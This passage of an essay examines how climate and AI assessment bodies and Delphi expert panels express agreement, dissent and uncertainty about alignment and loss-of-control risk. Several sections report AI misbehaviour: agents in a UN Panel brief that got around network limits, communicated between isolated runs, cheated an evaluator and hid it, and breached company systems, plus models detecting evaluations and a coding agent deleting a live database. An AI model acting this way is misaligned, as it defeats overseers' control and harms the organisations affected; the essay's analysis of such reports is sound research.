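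But in one version of the new scale, "very likely" starts at 65%, which is too vague for many decisions, and "likely" starts at 45%, so it could describe something that will probably not happen. For an alignment panel, printing a number beside every term is safer than adopting the new scale. Many readers will still get the wrong impression, but anyone who looks carefully can see what the panel meant. Budescu and colleagues also found that readers given narrower ranges narrowed their own, so a panel that can say "likely (80–90%)" should do so. These experiments mostly tested members of the public, and regulators who use such reports at work may interpret the terms more accurately.

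### How consistently authors apply them

The authors do not always agree on what the terms mean. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, counted the calibrated terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed some of their authors. Use of the terms had grown rapidly, from an average of 4.3 per page in the summaries of the fourth assessment to about 11 per page in the two most recent special reports.

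Some authors treated confidence and likelihood as two ways of expressing the same judgement, and chose likelihood when they had numbers. Others used likelihood only to report the result of an analysis, and used confidence for their overall judgement of whether the finding was true. For example, one report states that Arctic sea ice "very likely" decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. Under the first usage, this means the authors think the probability is at least 90%. Under the second, it means an analysis produced that probability, and readers still need to know how much the authors trust the analysis.

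Janzwood's interviewees also described time pressure and a lack of effective oversight, and many gave the wording lower priority than their other tasks. Authors used the terms differently in the chapters than in the summaries, which far more people read. In an earlier count that Janzwood extended, Katharine Mach and colleagues found that low-certainty statements became less common in the summaries between the fourth and fifth assessments. Someone who reads only the summary may therefore think scientists are more certain than the chapters suggest.

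An alignment panel would be much smaller than the IPCC, so one editor could check every use of a term. The panel would still have to decide beforehand which of the two readings of "likely" it meant.

### Three alignment claims on the grid

Alignment research has claims of very different kinds, and trying the grid on three of them shows how well it would cope. One reasonable placement is this:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
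|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | | Frontier models often suspect that someone is testing them | |
| **Medium agreement** | | | |
| **Low agreement** | A future AI system will seize control | Alignment training carries over to new situations | |

The claim about testing has the best support. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also supports the claim, and the more sceptical rating by Uuk and colleagues covered only older systems, so a panel could justify high confidence.

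The 96% figure measures how often one model raised the possibility that it was being tested in one set of tests, not the probability that a general claim about frontier models is true. An author could easily fall into the confusion that Janzwood found and write that frontier models "very likely" suspect tests, because 96% lies between 90% and 100%. The figure also doesn't show how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it suspected a test everywhere, it would not be distinguishing tests from real work.

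The evidence on alignment training appears to conflict. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

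The two statements come from the same company and can both be true, though readers who saw only "medium evidence, low agreement" would probably imagine two rival camps. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases like those in the test. This improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits, which is the kind of poor generalisation Lindsey describes. So the disagreement comes largely from the wording of the claim, which doesn't specify the kind of training or how often it has to work.

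Splitting the claim in two would help. Most researchers could probably accept that some kinds of alignment training improve behaviour in quite different situations. The evidence for this would still be medium at best, because the experiments come from one developer working on its own models. Researchers would still disagree about whether most alignment training has this effect, and the panel could then ask what further experiments would settle it.

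A rating of "low agreement" on the IPCC's grid doesn't show who disagrees or why. Alignment researchers might disagree because they have conflicting results, define alignment differently or want different standards of proof, and each of these calls for a different response from a funder or regulator. IPCC authors are supposed to give the reasons in their traceable accounts, but these are in the chapters, where few readers will look. An alignment panel would do better to follow each "low agreement" in its summary with a sentence that states the main positions and why they differ.

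The claim that a future system will seize control belongs in the bottom corner, where evidence is limited and agreement is low. Researchers have arguments about how it could happen and experiments on some of the steps, but they cannot observe the event and do not agree on what drives it. Under the IPCC's rules, a panel should give this claim neither a confidence level nor a likelihood. The panel could not turn survey answers about human extinction into a phrase such as "very unlikely", because the rules also require high confidence, which a survey cannot provide. This restriction is useful because readers would otherwise assume the phrase had the same backing as a climate projection.

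But "limited evidence, low agreement" also describes a minor technical question that a few people have studied and disagree about, so officials could easily take the label as a reason to ignore the matter. The claim might also never reach the summary. O'Reilly argues that the IPCC's key findings tend to leave out knowledge that does not fit the scales, because they have to use calibrated terms. Much of the case for and against an AI takeover is conceptual argument, which fits the scales badly.

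Mastrandrea and colleagues offer some protection against this. They encourage authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe consequences, advice that followed an assessment whose sea-level figures left out rapid ice-sheet flow. They also suggest assessing findings separately when one depends on another. A panel could apply this to the threat model that Leike sketched by separately assessing the evidence on whether training produces unintended goals, whether a model with such goals would hide them, and whether people could stop a model that had both the goals and the access to act on them. A single rating for the whole claim would hide which step researchers dispute most, and Field's small survey suggests that it is the last.

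Rating each step separately would still not settle the dispute over how much tests on today's models show about stronger ones. The evidence scale does not cover how far a result applies beyond the systems studied. Climate scientists also extrapolate, but they can rely on physical laws that will be the same in 2100. Alignment researchers have no comparable assurance that far more capable models will respond to training as today's do.

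A panel could deal with this by rating the evidence twice, once for the systems researchers have tested and once for much stronger ones, and by stating the argument that links the two. This could reveal disagreements that would not appear on the ordinary grid. For example, two members might agree that there is medium evidence that some alignment training carries over to new situations in tested systems. One might give the same rating for much stronger systems because models have so far changed gradually from one generation to the next. The other might call the evidence for those systems limited, because a model that understood its training well enough could behave differently once it had real power.

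## How have international AI reports handled disagreement?

Three international efforts to assess AI have dealt with alignment, and so far they reveal much more about what experts agree on than about who disagrees and why. International assessment of AI is much younger than the IPCC. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that grew out of conferences in April 2025 and May 2026.

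### Who writes, and who has the last word

The British government published the rules for the first Safety Report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, reports should state clearly where expert consensus exists and acknowledge where the wider expert community disagrees and why.

Under the same rules, the Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope, content and wording. The UN and each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. These nominees can only advise, whereas government delegates to the IPCC have to approve its summaries line by line.

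Having one person, Bengio, settle arguments makes it possible to publish often. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, after an interim version called *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the second came 13 months later. But this arrangement also makes the published account of a dispute depend heavily on Bengio's view of it, and he has publicly taken a side on existential risk.

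These rules covered only the first report and were to be reviewed before any later one. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a more collective arrangement. The Chair still had ultimate responsibility, but more than 30 writers jointly had full discretion over the content. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts, but none of the listed writers is from these companies.

The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members, but they serve in a personal capacity and write the Panel's reports. According to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN does not review or approve their findings.

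AI companies had a more direct role in Singapore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as academics, civil society groups and government safety institutes.

A statement that appears in all three documents is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be, because the groups behind them overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior advisers to the Safety Report and belong to the Singapore committee. Two more of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the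 UN Panel. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, who worked on the Safety Report, are two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore document. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. It probably makes the documents more consistent, but it also makes it easier for the same blind spot to appear in all of them.

### What happens to a dissenting view

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and the secretariat first try to resolve disputes by bringing the advisory panel to consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

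This comes closer to a proper dissent note than anything in the IPCC's main reports. But it has the same limitation as the footnotes in IPCC technical papers, because only nominees of governments and the UN can use it. An alignment researcher in the writing group who thought a sentence was wrong would have no right to a footnote, even though regulators and funders most need to know about that kind of disagreement.

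The 2026 edition's account of its process includes no such option. Bengio and colleagues write that the team considered reviewers' feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate", and their table of contents lists no appendix of differing views. They instead include a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The contributors are therefore named in the report without endorsing any particular finding.

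The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) makes a similar disclaimer, although its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The panel describes its preliminary report of July 2026 as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably should be "unanimous".

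A disclaimer like this protects the members but is of little use to readers. The Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. The disclaimer would be the same whether all 40 members accepted this finding or ten of them thought it too strong. The executive summary mentions no disagreement among experts on this or any other subject. It warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes", a risk that many AI researchers in the surveys thought overstated.

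The Panel had less than a year to produce this report and called it preliminary. On its page for the *Preliminary Report*, the Panel promises another annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, so it may yet develop a better method. A simple improvement would be to print beside each main finding how many members accept it.

### "Some experts" and "others"

The 2026 Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. Some believe that the most extreme outcome, human extinction, is plausible. Others reject this because they think AI systems will never have the necessary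 abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The section does not name the people on either side or estimate how many there are. It cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but these counts do not measure how many people hold each view.

The two groups may not even disagree. A 3% chance of extinction is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and a researcher who gives that estimate might well call extinction implausible. But 3% is also high enough for many people to want precautions, so the same researcher could belong with those who think the danger deserves attention. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether people disagree about how likely extinction is or only about how much risk is acceptable.

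The report attributes the disagreement to experts' differing views about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. According to the report, loss of control would require these same three conditions, so the explanation amounts to saying that experts disagree about every part of the problem. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and asking each of them which condition they most doubted would have taken a few minutes and produced a much more informative result.

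Elsewhere in the same report, the writers handle disagreement better, as these examples show.

| Question | What readers learn about the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Could people lose control of AI? | Some experts think it implausible and others think it deserves attention |
| How far will AI advance by 2030? | Four scenarios, from stalled progress to systems that match human remote workers, are all plausible |
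| Could AI progress suddenly become about three times faster? | AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8% |
| Will AI greatly reduce jobs and wages? | Some economists expect modest effects and others large ones, partly because they disagree about whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people |

The scenarios for 2030 come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Each describes what AI could do and how the world might get there, and gives a historical parallel. The parallel for stalled progress, for example, is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The scenarios help officials plan for more than one future, but they have no probabilities attached, so they don't show how many experts expect each one.

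The forecasts on faster progress are more useful. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than two, which is more precise than "experts disagree". The forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. That assumption looks like a crux, since learning it was true would change people's minds about the larger question.

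Readers can also check numerical forecasts against what happened. Bengio and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave even odds that AI models would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from the mathematics test FrontierMath. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Within eight months of the report's publication, readers could see that the forecast was much too cautious. They could not check a statement like "some experts consider such scenarios implausible" in the same way, because no event would show it was a mistake.

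The report's foreword presents the OECD and Forecasting Research Institute material as a way to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes. But the report uses this material in its chapter on capabilities and gives no forecasts in its section on loss of control. Caution is reasonable because nobody has a track record of forecasting such events, and a number can look more solid than it is. Still, the report could have included forecasts for the steps that might lead to loss of control, such as whether a model will copy itself to new servers outside a laboratory by a certain date.

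Another option is to rate the evidence without giving probabilities. Uuk and colleagues scored studies of dangerous behaviours by published rules, so a critic can trace each rating back to particular studies. They caution that their overall finding of weak plausibility reflects how immature the science of testing is and does not mean that the risk of losing control is low. The Safety Report's section on loss of control has neither ratings nor a rule for reaching them.

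The report records hardly any disagreement about alignment methods. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem and say it is unclear whether existing lines of research will be enough as systems become more capable. They list approaches including more varied training, examining a model's internal workings, using some AI systems to oversee others, and building systems that can predict but do not act. They don't rank these approaches or indicate which ones experts doubt. An official could learn what researchers are trying, but the list wouldn't help them choose between two companies' safety plans.

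### One incident, and two explanations of it

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers a much narrower subject. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

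The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the testing organisation METR, and wider research. According to the Panel's press release, it separates what the incident shows from possible future developments. It explains how training can produce unintended goals and considers how the same mechanisms could create greater dangers in more capable agents. It gives no probability or date for these dangers. The Panel adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

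This is a sensible way to organise an assessment of alignment, because people who disagree completely about the future can still agree on what the agents did in June. The assessment would also be fairly easy to update, since a new incident would change the first part without the Panel having to reopen the second.

The Panel is less precise about opinion. Neither its summary of the brief nor the press release mentions confidence levels or dissent notes. The Panel describes disagreement in almost the same words as the Safety Report. It says that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. "Dismiss" makes the second group sound hasty, and an outcome can be both plausible and highly unlikely.

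The meaning of "loss of control" has also changed. The brief applies the term whenever people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The Safety Report's definition is much stricter, requiring that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The OpenAI incident clearly does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped the agents. Whether it meets the Panel's is debatable, because the agents repeatedly got past limits that people had set. A survey asking experts how likely "loss of control" is would get different answers depending on which document they had read, even though Bengio helped lead the work on both.

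The sharpest disagreement about the brief is over the incident itself. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its developers had built it to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces the rules weakly. They think the Panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and they would rather rely on legal liability than on a contested story about catastrophe.

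Tucker and colleagues also object to how the Panel interprets the agents' text. In the brief, the Panel writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. The critics argue that the agents' text shows only what output was plausible given the training data and the context, and gives no grounds for attributing intentions. The Panel does caution that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and imply no humanlike mind, but the critics find that it does not keep to this elsewhere.

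Some of this criticism is too strong. The same caveat attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and the brief discusses liability, including how hard it is to prove what caused a harm. The critics also treat the meaning of a model's written reasoning as settled, when researchers are still investigating how accurately it reflects the causes of the model's behaviour.

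Part of the dispute is about what "misaligned" means. Agents that break into another company's servers are misaligned by the Safety Report's definition, whether or not they have anything like a mind or their developer was careless. A company can train a misaligned system and also be negligent in containing it.

The disagreement is also partly factual. If agents from the same training behaved well once they had legitimate ways to succeed and clear, enforced rules, Tucker and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger. If they still broke out, poor test design would explain less. The Panel's press release comes close to setting out these alternatives. It says the immediate lesson is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. But it presents these as two lessons from the incident,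 not as competing explanations with their own supporters.

The brief acknowledges disagreement about the distant future, where it is expected, but the critics mainly object to the explanation of an event that has already happened. A panel that separates findings from projections would therefore still need to look for dissent about its findings.

The Singapore document gives the critics some support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. In its *Preliminary Report*, the UN Panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Both claims can be true, but they suggest different priorities. A government that gave more weight to the Singapore document would probably enforce existing practices, while one persuaded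 by the UN Panel might spend more on research or slow development.

### Disagreement about what AI is

A panel can also settle a dispute through its definitions, without appearing to. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the definition of AI in the UN's preliminary report with earlier official ones. In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act restored "designed" in 2024. The UN Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers.

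Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who build AI and encourages readers to think of AI as a being that learns from experience. A later chapter of the preliminary report says that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm in one area, and Salvaggio thinks the definition undermines that claim.

The effect on policy is probably small. The UN Panel discusses at length how a few companies and countries dominate AI development, so its readers are unlikely to forget that people build these systems. An alignment researcher could also defend dropping "human-defined", since the worry is that a system may learn objectives that no human chose. But leaving out objectives altogether helps neither those who would keep "human-defined" nor those who would drop it. The Panel warns that agents may pursue goals that conflict with human intentions, and a definition that mentions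 neither goals nor intentions provides no basis for explaining that warning.

More seriously, a definition that 40 experts have accepted looks like neutral background even though people dispute it. An assessment could print the main alternatives beside its own definition and state which findings would change under each.

### Agreement on what to study

The Singapore Consensus avoids most of these difficulties because it deals with research priorities. The first version, from 2025, divided the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Incidents of misuse and malfunction have increased, so in the 2026 version Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues add a fourth area, making society more resilient when prevention fails.

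Several of the priorities concern alignment directly. One is to develop tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and might hide its abilities or its misalignment. Another is to find ways to check the oversight done by AI systems, which developers increasingly use to supervise other AI.

The authors report "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities", but the executive summary gives no figures for it. Even complete agreement on priorities would reveal little about how contributors see the threats. Suppose one contributor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will escape human control, and another thinks the chance is close to zero. Both could give high priority to tests that a model cannot fool. The first fears that a deceptive model will pass today's tests. The second may want to know whether a product will work as well for customers as it did in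 the laboratory, or may expect better tests to show that the fears are exaggerated. Uncertainty about a threat is a good reason to study it, so a field divided over the threat might agree on research more readily than one that had settled the question.

Agreement is also easy when the list of topics is long. The 2026 document covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child sexual abuse imagery, mental health, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control. A contributor who cares about only one of these can accept the others without giving anything up. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues make a similar point when they write that agreeing on where research should go puts each party at little or no competitive disadvantage. That is a good reason to expect countries and companies to cooperate on it, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence about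 questions on which they would have something to lose.

Listing a problem as a research priority implies that nobody has solved it yet. When people who work for AI developers accept that tests need to become harder for models to fool, they are admitting a weakness in the tests their own companies rely on. They contributed as individuals, so the admission does not bind their employers, but it would now be difficult to claim that only outside critics worry about the problem.

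The document also describes how mature some of the science is, which is closer to an assessment of evidence. It calls the science of child safety comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. For AI agents, it says the evidence behind its ten risk management principles varies considerably, with work on multi-agent systems among the least settled.

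But it mixes claims about threats into its account of priorities. It says tests need to improve because AI behaviour that undermines control is already a major obstacle to safety testing, and because such behaviour is an early warning of loss of control. A contributor might accept the first claim as a description of daily work and reject the second as speculation, and the published consensus would not show this disagreement.

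The organisers could ask contributors to divide a fixed research budget among the priorities and, separately, to estimate how likely each threat is. If contributors with very different estimates divided the budget similarly, funders could act on the priorities before the disagreement about threats is resolved.

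## How does a Delphi panel work, and what did one find about AI risk?

The Delphi method is a way to collect such estimates from many experts without bringing them together. Panel members answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this method to ask 272 people about 24 risks from AI, including misalignment (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

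### Rounds, feedback and revision

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that then worked mainly on defence, developed the Delphi method after the Second World War. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, say its purpose is to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts, so agreement was part of the aim from the start.

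Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) lists the method's basic features. Experts answer individually, usually by questionnaire, and nobody learns who gave which answer. The organisers report the answers back to the group, usually as statistics, and ask again. At the end, they express the group's opinion as a number, such as the median (the middle answer when all the answers are in order). Anonymity lets junior researchers contradict famous ones and lets famous researchers change their minds without embarrassment.

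Before the first round, the organisers have to choose the experts, write the questions and decide when the panel will stop. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, stop once the answers are close together, or stop once people no longer change their answers. A panel that stops only when its answers are close tends to report agreement, because it continues for as long as the experts disagree. If the panel instead stops when the answers no longer change, it can finish divided, and readers then know that another round would probably not have brought the experts closer together.

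The feedback can push people towards the middle. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The organisers find the range that contains the middle half of the answers and invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer. This can bring out a reason others had overlooked. But people inside the range don't have to defend their answers, so an expert who is short of time can avoid the extra work by moving into the range.

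Dalkey reports that answers usually converged strongly over successive rounds. Answers can converge without anyone learning anything. Suppose five experts put the chance that a safeguard will fail at 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 80%. If each moves halfway towards the median of 20%, the answers become 12.5%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 50%. The range has halved, but the median is still 20% and is no more likely to be right. Someone who saw only the last round would greatly underestimate how much the experts had disagreed at the start.

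### How accurate are Delphi panels?

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than "statistical groups", in which researchers combine people's separate answers. They did worse in two studies and tied in two. Compared with ordinary groups whose members talk to each other, Delphi groups did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures.

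The result against statistical groups suggests that the extra rounds can improve accuracy beyond what averaging achieves. But counting wins doesn't show how much accuracy improved, and Rowe and Wright caution that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original idea. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often leave out relevant details of how the researchers ran them. Two studies with opposite results may therefore have tested quite different procedures.

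Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, and nobody can yet check a panel's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. Delphi's track record is a fair reason to prefer it to an ordinary committee meeting, but not to protocols that score experts on questions with known answers.

### A version that looks for opposing views

Murray Turoff, who edited the handbook *The Delphi Method* with Harold Linstone, developed a variant called the policy Delphi. Its organisers look for the strongest opposing positions on an issue and the best arguments for each. They may deliberately recruit people who disagree, and the exercise succeeds if it includes every important position.

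A panel might be asked whether developers should rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems. Panelists would first propose options and arguments, then rate each option for desirability and feasibility and each argument for importance and validity. The organisers would pick out the items with the most divided ratings and ask panelists at both extremes to explain their ratings. If nearly everyone thought AI oversight desirable but half thought it infeasible, the dispute would be largely factual, and the next round could ask what evidence would settle it. If people disagreed about desirability instead, new experiments would probably help less.

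This takes more work than an ordinary Delphi and doesn't produce a single summary figure. The organisers also have a lot of influence, because they decide which arguments to pass on and how to word them. Still, it suits alignment well, since researchers there disagree about aims and standards of proof as well as facts, and a median would blend these disagreements.

### A panel on 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team is mostly at MIT or the University of Queensland, ran a more conventional Delphi, although they also collected reasons. They emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also approached professional networks and posted a form where anyone could volunteer. They could track responses only for the database and nominations, where they invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. Around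 100 of the 272 panelists therefore probably came through the networks or the form, and nobody knows how many others saw the invitation but didn't respond.

To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Panelists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

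The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three. Between rounds, panelists saw charts of the group's answers and other experts' comments, with an AI-written summary above the comments. The survey also filled in each person's previous answers, which made them easy to leave unchanged. This may have kept some people from moving towards the middle, but it may also have discouraged them from reconsidering.

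The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. Two of the 188 listed authors work at the bank, and many of the listed authors were panelists.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional AI-specific measures, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing it.

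### What the panel said about misalignment

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for misalignment and for the five risks with the highest average severity. "Competitive dynamics" means racing between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
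| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10% under business as usual. Adding these probabilities would be wrong because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. For example, "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both misaligned systems and malicious people.

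Misalignment is missing from the top five for severity, even though experts gave it a higher probability of catastrophe than false information, because the ranking uses average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates expected severity by multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by the share of points it received and adding the results. An expert who gives 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic has an expected severity of 2.55. Putting every point on level 3 and splitting the points equally between levels 1 and 5 both give an expected severity of 3. Misalignment got more weight on catastrophe than false information did but lower ratings otherwise, so a ranking by average severity understates how much of the concern is about the worst case.

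"Catastrophic" is also a broad category that includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or something like the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so the 17% covers purely financial disasters as well as mass deaths.

The question also left the comparison unclear, and one panelist asked whether to judge the total harm or the harm compared with a world without AI. In a comment on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. Grilo suggested that if they would barely change, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. This objection is stronger for inequality or cyberattacks than for misalignment, which cannot happen without AI.

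Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say the estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak check, because even a forecast of 2% would be within a factor of ten of the panel's 17%.

### The spread behind the averages

The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the average, not the range of expert opinion. With about 120 raters, an interval of that width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically lay from the average) of roughly 25 percentage points. Answers can't fall below zero, so most experts probably gave figures under the 21.5% average and a minority gave much higher ones. It is possible that few experts gave answers near the average.

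Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

The experts gave some of their reasons in written comments on misalignment. One expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned agent to carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems that would each do limited damage, and so put less weight on the extremes.

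Others disagreed about what the question meant. It was labeled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". One panelist argued that harm would come from human values in the model, not from goals of its own. Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while working through a checklist it has written. This panelist considered the agent to be pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one, whether or not it forms goals as people do. Tucker and colleagues raised much the same issue in their objection to the UN brief.

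This confusion became clear in the comments, but by then the panelists were already giving numbers for different things. An alignment panel could avoid some of this confusion by testing its definitions on people with opposing views before the first round.

Another weakness of the ranking is that different people rated each risk. Raters gave environmental harm a 12% average probability of catastrophe with mitigations, compared with 9% for misalignment. But at most 34 people rated environmental harm, all of whom claimed expertise in it, and people may specialise in a risk because it worries them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the panel as a whole considered environmental harm more dangerous.

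All the experts considered all the risks in only one question, which asked them to choose the three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity among those who said they knew about it.

### When does a panel agree?

For the vulnerability and responsibility ratings, Saeri and colleagues reported whether the panel had reached consensus, but they define consensus in three different ways. Their results section requires at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median. Their methods section adds that more than 60% must be exactly on the median, and a supplement puts that second threshold at 50%. Three imaginary panels of 100 experts, answering on a scale from 1 to 5, show how much the choice of definition matters.

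| Answers | 90% within one point | Also over 50% on the median | Also over 60% on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 answer 2, 20 answer 3, 40 answer 4 | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |
| 20 answer 3, 55 answer 4, 25 answer 5 | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |
| 12 answer 1, 20 answer 4, 68 answer 5 | No consensus | No consensus | No consensus |

In the first panel, the median is 3 and everyone is within one point of it, but 80 people are in two opposing groups. A rule based only on distance from the median would count this as complete agreement. Requiring more than 60% to choose the median rules it out, because only 20% did. The third panel fails every version of the rule even though 88 people gave one of the two highest ratings. The rule lets a sizeable minority at the far end of the scale prevent consensus. That is reasonable if the minority may know something the majority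 doesn't, but "no consensus" is a poor description of the result.

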